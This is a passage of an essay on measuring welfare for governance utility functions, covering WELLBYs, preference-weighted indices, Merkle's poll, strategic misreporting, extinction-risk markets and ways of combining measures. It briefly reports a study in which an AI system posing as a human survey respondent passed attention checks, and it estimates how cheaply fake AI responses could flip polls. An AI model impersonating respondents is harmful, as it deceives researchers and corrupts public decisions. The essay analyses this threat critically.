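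Suppose a city can afford one of two programmes, which cost the same:

| | Counselling | New parks |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | 4,000 | 100,000 |
| Gain per person | 0.7 points | 0.02 points |
| Duration | 2 years | 5 years |
| WELLBYs | 5,600 | 10,000 |
| Value at £13,000 each | £72.8 million | £130 million |

The parks produce more WELLBYs than counselling, but only if the gain of 0.02 points is right. If the true gain were 0.01, the parks would produce 5,000 WELLBYs, fewer than counselling. If answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, the city would have to survey about 80,000 people with new parks and 80,000 without to estimate the gain with a standard error of 0.01. So WELLBYs are most useful for policies that change some people's lives a lot.

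Few governments rely heavily on people's own reports. Carnegie UK's *Wellbeing Cost Benefit Analysis CBAx* (2026) recommends that governments across the UK copy New Zealand, whose Treasury includes WELLBYs among the values in its standard tool for appraising budget proposals. In Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026), a member of parliament asked the British Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, whether she would update the 2021 well-being guidance. She said that the government's main appraisal manual still recognised the importance of well-being, but did not commit to an update.

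### The case for a headline number

Burger, Courchesne and colleagues (2026), in *Using Subjective Well-Being as a Headline Indicator in Dashboards*, want governments to give such surveys a much larger role. Most rich countries now publish a dashboard of separate figures on health, income, housing and so on. Burger and colleagues object that politicians can pick the figures that suit them, and that a dashboard rarely shows how much one figure matters compared with another. They would put subjective well-being at the top, by which they mainly mean life satisfaction. Statisticians could then estimate how strongly each of the other figures affects it and weight them accordingly. (As with the bookshops, these estimates may mistake correlation for causation.)

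Another argument for using people's own reports is that surveys pick up what experts miss. Household spending may rise because food has become more expensive, which can look like progress unless someone asks the households. American women report less happiness than they did in the 1970s, although the wage gap has narrowed. This supports the argument, since no list of objective conditions would have revealed the decline. But a government that saw the decline wouldn't have known what to do about it, because researchers still don't know exactly why it happened.

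Burger and colleagues would publish other figures alongside life satisfaction because it can't rise above 10, may take years to respond to a policy, and doesn't measure inequality or what the present generation uses up.

### Letting people's choices set the weights

A single question about well-being may also miss things people care about. *What Do Happiness Data Mean?* describes a small but growing literature in which people systematically make choices other than those they believe would maximise their reported well-being. A father might take a job he expects to dislike because it will pay for his daughter's education. On a desire theory of welfare, his welfare depends on getting what he wants, so a government that maximised his satisfaction would be pursuing the wrong goal.

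The economists Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Nichole Szembrot developed an alternative that asks about many aspects of life and infers their weights from choices. One survey asks people to rate each aspect of their lives. Another asks them to choose between options that improve different aspects. The change in a person's index is then approximately

m₁Δw₁ + m₂Δw₂ + … ,

where Δw is the change in an aspect and m is its weight, meaning how much a small improvement in it is worth to her. Suppose health has a weight of 0.75 and freedom from anxiety 0.2. A policy that improves her health by 4 points but makes her anxiety worse by 10 changes the index by 3 − 2, so she is slightly better off. The formula works only for small changes, because the weights themselves shift as her life changes.

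About 4,600 American adults took the choice survey online in December 2011. It covered 136 aspects of well-being drawn from works of philosophy, psychology and economics. Each question offered two options that differed on two to six aspects, such as slightly better health in one and much more free time in the other. Some questions were about respondents' own lives, and others asked them to vote on a national policy.

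When people chose for themselves, they gave the most weight to their family's well-being, health, financial security, and being a good, moral person. Their own life satisfaction ranked eleventh. Social status and power over others ranked at the bottom, though this may partly reflect what people like to believe about themselves.

When respondents voted on policy, they gave the most weight to freedom from corruption, injustice and abuse of power. The researchers' short account for the IMF sets that weight at 1. On the same scale, health and financial security get almost 0.75, while people not feeling anxious, which one of the four British survey questions measures, gets less than 0.25.

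An average can hide strong disagreement about these weights. In the policy questions, liberals ranked the condition of animals, nature and the environment first, while conservatives ranked it 113th. Conservatives ranked people's ability to have and raise children eighth, while liberals ranked it 111th. A single national set of weights would therefore settle a political dispute by averaging people's answers.

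For *What Do People Want?* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), 896 online respondents made over half a million choices involving 126 aspects of well-being. They valued family, money and health most. Preferences varied a lot within demographic groups but not between them, so a government couldn't capture the differences by giving separate weights to men and women, or to young and old.

Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2017), in *Challenges in Constructing a Survey-Based Well-Being Index*, list several problems with the method:

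- Aspects can overlap. If "how much you like your life" and "how much you enjoy your life" mean the same thing to people, an index with both counts it twice. The researchers' list had by then grown to more than 2,000 possible aspects.
- People may hide motives they are ashamed of, such as racism or a wish for power.
- People may not hold other things constant. Someone who imagines a more meaningful life may also imagine a happier one, so the weight on meaning comes out wrong.
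- Splitting an aspect may inflate it. The weights on separate parts of health could add up to more than the weight on health as a whole.

The last problem would give interest groups something to lobby for. If splitting health into ten questions raised its total weight, hospitals would want ten questions, and every other group would want its own concern split too.

### Do the numbers mean the same thing to everyone?

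Averaging answers assumes that the steps on the scale are equal. Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argued in 2019 that happiness surveys can't justify this assumption, because they show only the order of the answers. Suppose everyone in town A answers 7, while in town B half answer 5 and half answer 10. B has the higher average, 7.5. But if each step above 7 adds half as much happiness as each step below it, a 10 is worth only 8.5, B's average falls to 6.75, and A is better off.

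Burger and colleagues accept that policies based on average scores may favour the wrong group, and that some measured gains may be statistical illusions. They recommend looking at the whole distribution of scores, and point to tests that researchers have since developed. Suppose people who give the same answer are equally well off. If one policy leaves at least as many people at or above every point on the scale as another does, it is at least as good, however far apart the points are. Many policies won't meet this condition, especially those that help some people and hurt others. For these, a designer has to choose how far apart the points are, and should check whether other plausible spacings would change the decision.

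People may also change how they use the scale. A woman who answered 7 while she was ill might answer 7 again after recovering, because she now expects more. Benjamin and colleagues suggest asking people to rate the same fictional lives each time. If she rated a fictional neighbour's life at 6 before and 5 now, her standards have probably risen by about a point, so her second 7 corresponds to about an 8 on her old scale. This assumes she judges the neighbour and herself by the same standard. They also suggest comparing changes in her ratings with what she says when asked directly whether her life has improved, and with physical measurements where these exist. They call this research a high priority, which suggests that much remains unknown.

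Adaptation is harder to correct because a person may use the scale consistently and still give an answer that worries us. Amartya Sen observed that people who are destitute or under someone's control may report being fairly satisfied because they have adjusted to their circumstances. Burger and colleagues reply that homeless people typically report lower well-being, and that it is paternalistic to insist that someone should be unhappy. They add that adaptation can't be complete, or national averages would never change.

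But even partial adaptation is enough to misdirect a government. Suppose two groups each lose 2 points of life satisfaction when they become poor, and after three years one group has regained 1.5 points because its members have stopped hoping for anything better. A government that counted WELLBYs would send its money to the other group. A hedonist might accept this if the group that adapted really feels better, but most other theories of welfare imply that its members are still missing something. Questions about specific facts, such as how often they skipped a meal or whether they may leave the house alone, would reveal what they lack.

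Adaptation also gives the optimiser an easy way to raise the score. If satisfaction depends on expectations, a government could lower expectations by keeping people from learning how well others live.

### Merkle's annual poll

A more radical proposal makes people's reports the entire welfare function. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle (2016), in *DAOs, Democracy and Governance*, wants to keep Hanson's decision markets but drop the elected representatives who define welfare. Each year every citizen would rate the past year from 0, the worst possible, to 1, the best possible. The average of these ratings is that year's collective welfare, A. The markets forecast a longer-term score, D, in which each year counts 5% less than the one before:

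Dᵢ = 0.05Aᵢ + 0.95Dᵢ₊₁.

About half the weight falls in the first 14 years. Anyone could propose a bill, and it would become law if, for a week, traders expected D to be higher with it than without it. Merkle argues that citizens don't need to understand policy, because they only have to know whether they have had a good year. Even a starving five-year-old could be included, as long as someone could work out that her rating would not be 1.

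An average like this needs a rule for counting people who die. Suppose three citizens report 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, for an average of 0.6. If the third dies and drops out, the average rises to 0.85, so the government would gain by letting miserable people die. Merkle instead keeps the dead in the average. If the third citizen counts as 0 after her death, the average falls to about 0.57.

The rule still gives the government less reason to save her than to save the others, because her death lowers the total by only 0.1. Merkle thinks it would be more correct to ask people in advance what number to record for their own deaths, and he expects most to choose something close to 0. But if she chose 0.3 during a bad year and went on reporting 0.1, the government would have a reason to want her dead, so recording 0 for every death seems safer.

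Merkle's measure doesn't count the welfare of non-citizens. He acknowledges that it would favour a war that benefited citizens and killed only non-citizens, and he treats this as an argument for extending the measure to all of humanity.

### Why a citizen who wants influence would report 0 or 1

Merkle's system chooses policies by the difference they make to people's reports, so a citizen has more influence if her report changes more. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal must choose between policies A and B:

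| | Ann | Ben | Cal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, honest reports | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| B, honest reports | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| A, Ann exaggerates | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| B, Ann exaggerates | 0 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.39 |

B wins if everyone is honest, but A wins if traders expect Ann to report 1 under A and 0 under B. These extreme reports give her the most influence, because each extra hundredth she reports raises the average by the same amount. Ben and Cal can exaggerate too, and then B wins again by two votes to one. The poll has then become a majority vote and no longer shows how much each person gains or loses, which was its main advantage over voting. Suppose B would lower Ann's welfare by 0.5 and raise Ben's and Cal's by only 0.08 each. Honest reports would make A win, but if all three exaggerated, B would still win.

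This strategy faces practical obstacles. Ann reports after the policy has taken effect, so she influences the choice only if traders can predict what she will report. In a country of 10 million, raising her report from 0.6 to 1 changes the average by only 0.00000004. Organised groups have a better chance. If 1% of citizens prefer A by 0.1 and report honestly, they add 0.001 to its lead, but if they exaggerate fully, they add 0.01. A farmers' union could announce that its members will all report 0 if the government cuts subsidies.

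Hanson's argument that a culprit would have to make a credible promise in secret doesn't apply here, because the union can make its threat openly and nobody can prove that its members aren't miserable. A secret ballot would help a little. Once the subsidies were gone, a farmer would gain nothing personally by carrying out the threat, and traders might doubt that he would. But he might do it anyway out of anger or loyalty.

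Merkle calls the poll the most likely point of attack, but he worries mainly about corruption of the process. He notes that the system has a strong incentive to get everyone to report 1, and that the way officials ask the question affects the answer. He most fears a government that stimulates the pleasure centres of people's brains and leaves them permanently blissful. As safeguards, he suggests making the polling procedure unchangeable and opening markets on whether someone has corrupted the vote, with the answers counting against the score, but neither would stop a citizen from exaggerating.

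### Frey and Stutzer's warning

Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer, economists who study happiness, warned that governments and citizens would manipulate a happiness measure once it guided policy. A government can choose the questions, the weights and whom to survey, and citizens can misreport their happiness to get the policies they want.

Burger and colleagues reply that there is no evidence of citizens doing this, and that life satisfaction would only be a headline figure, so officials could aim at the conditions that support it instead. The absence of evidence means little, because few decisions depend on existing surveys, as with Campbell's Chicago census. Their second reply is an argument against putting life satisfaction in a governance utility function, because such a function makes the figure a target by definition.

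Language models have made it cheaper to tamper with surveys. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood reported that an AI system posing as a survey respondent passed 99.8% of the standard attention checks researchers use to catch bots and careless people. He estimated that adding between 10 and 52 fake responses, at about five cents each, would have reversed the predicted winner in each of seven national polls before the 2024 American election.

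Those races were close, but a welfare survey could be vulnerable too. Suppose 10,000 people answer online and average 7. Adding 345 fake respondents who all answer 10 raises the average to 7.1 and costs about $17. In a country of 10 million, a real 0.1-point rise lasting a year would be worth a million WELLBYs, or £13 billion at the Treasury's price. Drawing names from a population register and interviewing people in person would keep out most fake respondents, but it wouldn't stop an AI system from persuading real citizens to answer differently.

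### Paying for honest answers

In 2004 Dražen Prelec of MIT proposed a way to reward honest answers that nobody can check. In his scheme, the Bayesian truth serum, each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer. She earns a bonus for an accurate prediction. Her answer is scored by dividing the share of people who gave it by the share that people typically predicted, then taking the logarithm, so answers that are more common than predicted score highest.

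Suppose a survey asks whether people had a good year. Everyone knows that the country either prospered, and 70% of people had a good year, or struggled, and only 30% did, with both equally likely. Ann had a good year, which makes her 70% confident that the country prospered, so she predicts that 58% of people will say yes. Someone who had a bad year predicts 42%.

If the country prospered, 70% of people say yes, but the geometric mean of their predictions is about 53%, so "yes" scores about 0.28 and "no" about −0.43. If the country struggled, the two scores swap. Ann's expected score is therefore about 0.07 if she says yes and −0.22 if she says no. More generally, a person's own experience leads her to expect others to underestimate how common that experience is, so reporting it gives her the highest expected score.

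Some evidence suggests that the idea works for embarrassing questions. In a 2012 survey of over 2,000 psychologists, those who heard that the serum would reward honesty admitted to more questionable research practices. But people who misreport their welfare to change a policy have a different motive, so the result may not apply to them.

The scheme depends on others answering honestly and on people starting with similar beliefs about the country. If everyone swapped "yes" and "no", they would earn just as much as by telling the truth. The scheme also doesn't solve the problem that two people may mean different things by a 7.

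Organised groups could accept the loss from lying. If the scheme paid £10 per point, lying would cost Ann about £2.90, which is enough to deter one citizen whose report has almost no effect. Lying would cost a union with 100,000 members about £290,000, but if it won them a tariff worth £5,000 each, they would gain £500 million. Raising the payments enough to deter them would turn the survey into a large lottery in which people's income depended on guessing their neighbours' answers.

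### Applying the six tests

Self-reports do best on their causal link to welfare. On most theories, being satisfied with one's life is either part of welfare or fairly good evidence of it, and people's answers can reflect things that no designer thought to measure. Self-reports do much worse on how hard they are to fake and how easily faking can be detected. A doctor has to break the law to falsify a death certificate, but anyone can exaggerate an answer without effort or penalty, and there is no other record of how satisfied they are to check it against.

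Random sampling makes organised exaggeration harder. To raise the average in a sample of 10,000 by 0.1, a group needs about 333 people to say 10 instead of 7. If the group doesn't know whom the agency will choose, it has to persuade about 3.3% of the whole population. The agency should keep the names of those chosen secret and look for sudden increases in answers of 0 and 10, especially in places where health, employment and suicide rates haven't changed.

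Taking the median of several agencies' surveys wouldn't protect against dishonest citizens, because every agency would be asking the same population. Burger and colleagues describe measures of mood, based on social media posts and internet searches, that correlate reasonably well with surveys. These measures don't depend on interviewers, but people could distort them by flooding social media with automated posts.

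Britain publishes average satisfaction every quarter, so each figure appears soon, but satisfaction itself may take years to respond to a policy. A minister who wants a higher figure before an election therefore has more reason to change the survey than to improve people's lives.

A government can easily manipulate how a survey measures welfare without anyone noticing. Burger and colleagues say that changes in wording probably have small effects, but that the order of the questions can matter more. Angus Deaton found that Americans rated their lives noticeably lower when an interviewer had just asked them about politics. A government could raise its score by moving the political questions to the end, even if every respondent answered truthfully. The law should fix the whole questionnaire, including the order of its questions. When a change is necessary, the agency should give the old and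 new versions to randomly chosen halves of the sample and subtract the difference.

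## How can the survival of humanity be measured and counted?

Hanson points out that nobody can collect on a bet after humanity dies out, so a betting market's prices reflect only futures in which the market still exists to pay people. Traders who price welfare are therefore estimating how well people will live if humanity survives.

Suppose welfare is 100 and humanity has a 1% chance of dying out. Policy A would raise welfare to 102 among survivors but raise the risk of extinction to 5%. A trader who buys the asset for A gets 102 in every future where she gets anything. The price settles at 102, against 100 for the status quo, and A becomes law. But if extinction counts as 0, expected welfare is

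0.95 × 102 = 96.9 with the policy, and 0.99 × 100 = 99 without it.

The country should have rejected A. To justify the extra risk, the policy would have had to raise welfare among survivors above 104.2.

### Estimating the danger afterwards

Hanson would ignore this bias if it were small enough. A policy that adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction lowers expected welfare by only 0.001 points on this scale, a change no market could detect.

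If the bias might be large, he would use the agencies' hindsight estimates of the chances of destruction. The official score would then average people's actual welfare with what it would have been after each kind of destruction, weighted by those chances. If survivors under policy A have a welfare of 102 and the agencies estimate the risk at 5%, the official score is 96.9. Traders who expect this will price A at 96.9, and the country will reject it.

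This works only if the agencies get the risk roughly right. If they estimate it at anything below about 2.9%, A scores more than 99 and wins. A minister who wants A doesn't need to manipulate the income and health figures if the agencies report a risk of 2% instead of 5%.

Even honest agencies could underestimate a policy's risk in hindsight, because survival is evidence that the policy was safe. Suppose policy A is equally likely to be harmless or to have a 90% chance of killing everyone, so the overall risk is 45%. Survivors would reasonably conclude that A was probably harmless, and by Bayes' rule they would estimate that the risk had been only about 8%. The law should therefore require the agencies to estimate the risk from the evidence available when the policy passed.

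### A yes-or-no record of survival

In *Ways to Choose A Futarchy Welfare Measure*, Hanson mentions the much simpler option of scoring 1 if the nation survives in some sufficient form over a very long period and 0 if it doesn't. Foreigners could hold the stakes and settle a bet on this score, so its price could reflect the risk to the nation. Such a bet doesn't work for humanity as a whole, because someone who buys an asset that pays $1 if humanity survives for 500 years can ignore the futures in which it dies out. The price would therefore reveal little about the danger.

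The long wait also makes it awkward to change the definition of welfare often, because bets made under an old measure last until every figure they depend on is known. If a legislature amended a 500-year measure every year, traders could end up holding bets on 500 different versions of it. Hanson suggests defining total welfare as a combination of this year's welfare and the total as officially defined next year. Traders would then wait only a year to be paid, but any later legislature could drop survival from the definition.

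Survival is hard to fake, but a government could achieve it by sacrificing everything else. A regime that kept ten thousand people under guard in bunkers might score 1, the same as a flourishing country. "Sufficient form" is also open to dispute, since a country may merge with a neighbour or lose a war and keep its name.

### Counting near-catastrophes

A government could instead count events that might have led to catastrophe but didn't, such as false alarms in nuclear warning systems or escapes of dangerous viruses from laboratories. These happen repeatedly and people survive to learn from them, so forecasters who bet on too many or too few will lose money. Someone who bets each year on humanity's survival will win every time until extinction, however great the danger.

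If one serious near miss in 200 turned into a catastrophe, cutting near misses from four a year to two would lower the yearly risk from about 2% to 1%. But nobody can check the one-in-200 rate for a catastrophe that has never happened, and it probably differs between false alarms and escaped viruses.

Near misses are also easy to hide, because often only the people who would be blamed for one know about it. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be false and didn't pass it on. The public learned of this only years later. A government that lost points for every incident would want to hide them, much as police departments under pressure failed to record complaints. It could also lower the count without lying by switching off some warning systems, which would make a real catastrophe more likely.

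### Tickets to a shelter

Traders can bet on disaster if they hold something that keeps its value until shortly before the end. In *Refuge Markets*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson suggests a ticket to a shelter. The shelter would always have people living in it and sell some places for particular dates. *Compare Refuge, Resort* adds a nearby hotel that is just as basic but offers little protection. Changes in wealth and interest rates should affect both kinds of ticket similarly, so Hanson would measure danger by how many hotel tickets it takes to buy one shelter ticket.

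Suppose a week in either the shelter or the hotel is worth $100 as lodging, and someone would pay $1 million to be in the shelter if disaster struck that week. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000, the protection is worth another $100, so a shelter ticket costs as much as two hotel tickets. Hanson would also sell tickets that are valid only if the government adopts a certain policy, such as a geoengineering programme. If a shelter ticket costs as much as three hotel tickets with the programme and two without it, traders think the programme would double the risk.

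A ticket holder can profit even if the disaster never happens, by selling when other people become more worried. *Bets on an Extreme Future* suggests that such bets on how people will bet closer to the event may be the best way to calibrate beliefs about extreme outcomes.

One reader objected that those in power would confiscate the tickets in a crisis. Hanson answers a similar worry, that managers might turn ticket holders away, by saying this would distort advice about a policy only if traders thought the policy changed the chance of holders being turned away. That seems right, though a policy that gave the army emergency powers might well change that chance. A more serious limitation is that the price reflects only disasters a shelter can protect against, because nobody will pay extra for a place if the people inside would die too. The market might also be tiny. Hanson mentions a $2 million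 shelter that holds 36 people, so a company could change the ratio cheaply unless subsidies attracted many traders.

### Interest rates as a sign of expected doom

Long-term interest rates come from a far larger market. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that people who expect humanity to die out have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them higher real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. But people who expect to be much richer also save less, because they will need the money less.

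A simple version of the argument assumes that people value consumption logarithmically and are certain about growth. The real interest rate for one year, r, is then given by

1 + r = (1 + g) / (β(1 − p)),

where g is growth in consumption, p is the chance of extinction during the year, and β is how much people value next year relative to this one. If β is 0.99, growth is 2% and there is no risk, the rate is about 3.0%. A 1% risk of extinction raises it to about 4.1%, but so does an increase in growth from 2% to 3% with no risk at all.

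Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, compare two extremes, "doom" and "bliss", where bliss means growth so fast that it ends material scarcity. Investments would be worthless to their owners in either case, so both would affect asset prices in the same way. Comparing risky assets with safe ones might distinguish ordinary growth from these extremes, but not doom from bliss.

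They also studied US government bonds around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024, and found that yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average. According to their simplified model, investors now expected slower growth, or a yearly chance of doom or bliss about 0.13 percentage points lower, or some of both. A government that used bond yields to measure danger would have concluded that danger had fallen, even if investors had only come to expect slower growth.

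Low rates may also mean that investors are wrong. In their original essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real interest rates at 30- to 50-year horizons were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive within that time or markets were radically underestimating how soon it would.

A company would need enormous sums to move the yield on American government bonds, but a central bank can lower it by buying bonds. A government rewarded for low yields could therefore raise its score without making anyone safer.

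### Scoring forecasters against each other

Somebody has to make Hanson's hindsight estimates. Forecasters are usually rewarded once it is clear who was right, which is impossible here. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing forecasters with strong records into separate teams and paying each person according to how close she comes to the other team's median answer. If she expects the others to work hard and answer honestly, her best guess about their answer is also her best guess about the truth. To estimate a policy's effect, the organiser asks for the risk without it and the risk if it took effect immediately, then subtracts one from the other.

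In a test of the method, 1,284 people forecast things such as oil prices, temperatures and COVID-19 cases about four weeks ahead. Those who could win a prize for matching a panel of top forecasters were about as accurate as those who could win one for being right, and more accurate than those with no reward for accuracy. The matching group did slightly worse than the group rewarded for being right on a second measure, which covered the whole range of outcomes each person thought possible. These results are encouraging, but they may not hold for forecasts of extinction, because people know far less about it than about next month's oil price.

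The scheme can also reward laziness. If three forecasters predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, they can all answer zero without doing any research, and all win. Karger and colleagues show in a simple model that one forecaster who always does the research can prevent this, provided the others know she is taking part and expect that careful research would lead them to her answer. Friends on opposite teams could still agree on their answers in advance, so the organisers should keep the teams' membership secret and use more than two teams.

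None of this corrects an error that all the forecasters share. If a government published its own estimate of 1%, forecasters might converge on that figure just because each expected the others to, and the government would then have set the official risk estimate without bribing anyone.

The score also depends on which forecasters are chosen. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament that brought together specialists and superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent forecasting records. The specialists were more pessimistic, and four months of argument hardly changed either group's views. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI specialist put it at 3%. If survivors have a welfare of 100 and extinction counts as 0, switching from one panel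 to the other changes the score by about 2.6 points, which is more than the 2 points survivors gain from policy A.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that the method would be worth using even if it improved forecasts only modestly, and only for the next one to five years, because so many lives are at stake.

### A million people in space

In Overcoming Bias' *Culture-Guiding Futarchy*, Hanson more recently proposed giving perhaps 30% of the weight to a distant goal that a collapsed civilisation couldn't reach, such as the date when a million people live in space. The rest would go to ordinary aims such as peace, income, respect and leisure. This approach doesn't require estimating the risk, and early test markets could help identify which goal and weight would be most likely to prevent collapse.

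The collapse Hanson has in mind would be slow. The Generalist's *Modern meditations* summarises his view that the world now has a single dominant culture, with too little competition between groups to weed out harmful changes, and that falling fertility is one such change. On Overcoming Bias, he explains his fear that small, insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, will replace most of this culture. Preventing this might require large sacrifices. He thinks people would abandon an everyday goal that demanded them, but might suffer proudly for a sacred one.

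Some readers reject this account. One commenter on Overcoming Bias argues that contraception and women's education lowered fertility without much change in values, and that civilisation is unlikely to collapse. Hanson doubts that futarchy is up to the task, because even the best experts have little idea how a government could change a culture cheaply. He notes that two thirds of companies' attempts to change their cultures fail, and suggests practising on companies first.

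The goal could be useful even if Hanson is wrong about culture, because a collapse from any cause would delay it. If the decline were gradual, traders could see it coming and sell. But the goal does little to guard against sudden extinction. If policy A also brought space settlement forward by ten years among survivors, the market would favour A even more strongly.

Discounting weakens the incentive further. At a discount rate of 3% a year, in line with Hanson's simplest GDP+, a benefit 200 years away counts for about 0.27% of its full value, and one 190 years away for about 0.36%. If reaching the goal were worth 100 points before discounting and had a 30% weight, reaching it in 190 years instead of 200 would add only about 0.03 points. If the law instead awarded 0.2 points for each year gained, up to 100 points over 500 years, reaching the goal a decade sooner would add 0.6 points after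 weighting. The effect of a 30% weight is therefore unclear until the law specifies how to convert dates into points.

A government could also reach the goal while people fared badly. It could tax the poor to build rockets, or send a million conscripts to cramped space stations for a day. A reader of Overcoming Bias' *Futarchy Futurism* objects that long-term goals like these may only be means to what people really value, and that markets should judge whether they work. This objection is strong if the goal is meant to prevent collapse, because the function would keep rewarding space settlement even if it turned out not to help. It is weaker for people who want humanity to settle space anyway.

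### Applying the six tests

The easiest way to game these measures is to change a risk estimate. Lowering the official estimate for policy A from 5% to 2% raises its score by about 3 points, as much as raising everyone's welfare by about 3%. A risk estimate therefore needs more protection than most statistics, even though it may come from a few dozen people.

Several panels of forecasters would help, especially if some were abroad. Extinction threatens every country, so foreign forecasters have reason to care about the answer, and few would profit from another country's policy. But panels that read the same reports may make the same mistakes.

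False estimates are very hard to detect. If a government reports a yearly risk of 0.1% and the truth is 1%, humanity will most likely survive the year either way. Near misses and shelter tickets could be tracked outside the function as a check on the estimates. If laboratory accidents doubled while the official risk fell, somebody should have to explain why.

Welfare depends on survival, since nobody can live well after extinction, but people could survive for centuries in misery. The time needed to get a result depends on the measure. Forecasters can answer within weeks and bond prices change every day, but a record of long-term survival would take centuries to collect.

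Even extinction needs a careful definition. The tournament counted humanity as extinct once fewer than 5,000 people were left. A legislature also has to decide what score to give extinction. If welfare is 100 and extinction counts as 0, each extra percentage point of extinction risk lowers expected welfare by one point. Someone who cares about all the generations that would never live might score extinction at −1,000, in which case each extra percentage point would lower expected welfare by eleven points.

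## How should several measures be combined into one function?

None of the measures described so far could safely serve as the whole function, so a designer will want several and will need a rule to combine them into one score. The rule determines how much of one thing the optimiser may sacrifice for another, and which measures someone trying to fake the score would gain most by targeting.

### Four rules

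Suppose the function uses health, income and life satisfaction, and each measure stands at 100 in a starting year. The designer could combine them in several ways:

- A weighted sum multiplies each measure by a weight and adds the results. If the weights add up to 1, the score also starts at 100. A big enough gain in one measure makes up for any loss in another.
- A geometric mean multiplies the three measures together and takes the cube root. A 1% rise counts the same in any measure, and the score is zero if any measure is zero.
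- A minimum takes the lowest of the three, so gains in the others count for nothing.
- A sum with floors ranks policies by a weighted sum, but rejects any policy that would push a measure below its floor.

When measures are added together, the choice of units can change whether a policy raises or lowers the score. Suppose a policy raises life expectancy from 80 to 82 and lowers average income from $50,000 to $49,000. If we add years to thousands of dollars, the score rises from 130 to 131. If we add years to dollars, it falls from 50,080 to 49,082. The geometric mean rises in either case, because changing the units multiplies every score by the same number.

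Setting every measure to 100 in the same starting year puts them on a common scale, but the result then depends on which year is chosen. If income is low that year because of a recession, each later dollar will count for more points.

### An attack on each rule

In this example with invented prices, an attacker has a budget of 100. Faking one point costs 1 for life satisfaction, 4 for income and 10 for health.

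If the score is a sum with equal weights, she spends everything on life satisfaction, which rises from 100 to 200. The score rises to (200 + 100 + 100)/3, or 133.3. The same plan is still best if the score is a geometric mean, which rises to 126.0. This is because even her last unit of money raises life satisfaction by 0.5%, while spending it on income would raise income by only 0.25%.

If the score is the minimum of the three measures, she has to raise all three together, which costs 15 per point. Her budget buys about 6.7 points, so the score reaches only about 106.7.

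| Rule | Score after the attack | Cost of faking a 10-point rise | Score if one measure reads 30 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | 133.3 | 30 | 90 |
| Geometric mean | 126.0 | 33 | 88.8 |
| Minimum | 106.7 | 150 | 70 |
| Equal-weight sum with floors at 80 | 133.3 | 30 | Below a floor |

A weighted sum can protect against faking as well as the minimum does if each measure's weight is proportional to the cost of faking it. Here the weights are 1/15, 4/15 and 10/15. Each unit of money then adds 1/15 of a point whichever measure she spends it on, so her budget again buys 6.7 points. But health now has ten times the weight of life satisfaction because it is harder to fake, and people may not care about it ten times as much. A designer who is unsure how much people value each measure still has a reason to give more weight to the ones that are harder to fake.

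### The minimum's price

The drawback of the minimum is that one bad reading determines the score, as the last column of the table shows. Suppose the true values of all three measures are 100, and the agencies measure health and income precisely, but the reading for life satisfaction has a standard deviation of 10. In about half of all years, that reading will fall below 100 and become the score. The score will therefore average about 96 instead of the true 100.

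Surveying enough people to halve the error would raise the average score by about 2 points without making anybody better off. Adding measures makes the problem worse. If 20 measures all have a true value of 100 and a measurement error with a standard deviation of 5, the lowest reading will average about 91.

Sabotage is also easy under the minimum. If life satisfaction is the lowest measure, and lowering it takes as much effort as raising it, 30 units of effort spent lowering it would take 30 points off the minimum but only 10 off the equal-weight sum. A union whose members threatened to report that they were miserable would therefore have three times as much power under the minimum as under the sum.

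Hanson's advice to include every important factor, however noisy the measurement, is right if the function is a weighted sum. Traders price the expected sum, and errors that average zero don't change it. But if the function is a minimum, the advice is wrong, because noise in any measure lowers the expected score.

A measure that is easy to fake has the opposite effect. Suppose the designer adds an online poll that costs only 0.1 a point to fake. The attacker can buy 1,000 points in the poll and lift an equal-weight sum of the four measures from 100 to 350. Under the minimum, she has to raise all four together at 15.1 a point, so the score reaches 106.6, slightly less than it would without the poll. A designer who uses a sum can therefore follow Hanson's advice about noisy measures, but should give very little weight to any measure that is cheap to fake.

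### What floors can do

Floors protect against neglect. Suppose a policy would raise income by 60 points and lower health by 30, from 100 to 70. The equal-weight sum rises by 10, so the policy would be approved if there were no floors. A floor of 90 on health blocks it unless its supporters fake 20 points of health, which costs 200. Floors don't stop the attack in the illustration, because the attacker never lowers any measure.

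The law has to define what counts as breaking a floor. If a floor of 90 for health applies only to the expected figure, the law will allow a policy that is equally likely to leave health at 120 or at 70, since the average is 95. Limiting the chance that health ends up below 90 would be safer.

A floor that is too close to the present level will cause false alarms. If a measure is really at 100 and its readings have a standard deviation of 5, it will read below a floor of 90 in about 2% of years. With 20 such measures, at least one will do so in about 37% of years. Readings would almost never fall below a floor of 80 by chance, but a floor that low would allow more real harm.

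With a strict floor, a tiny gain in a measure just below it outweighs any loss in the others. A gentler floor reduces the score in proportion to the shortfall. The United Nations' *Counting What Counts* (2026), a report by the Secretary-General's expert group on measures beyond GDP, describes an index that works this way. It starts with household disposable income per person, adjusted for inequality. It then reduces that figure for each other dimension, such as health or environmental quality, that falls short of a benchmark such as the median. If adjusted income is $30,000 and poor health reduces it by 10%, the country scores $27,000.

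A country that is already above the health benchmark gains nothing by faking a better figure. Capping each measure can give an ordinary sum similar protection. If no measure in the illustration could count for more than 110, the attacker would have to spread her money across measures, and the score would reach only 108.3. But the optimiser would then have no reason to produce real gains above the cap.

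### The Human Utility Factor

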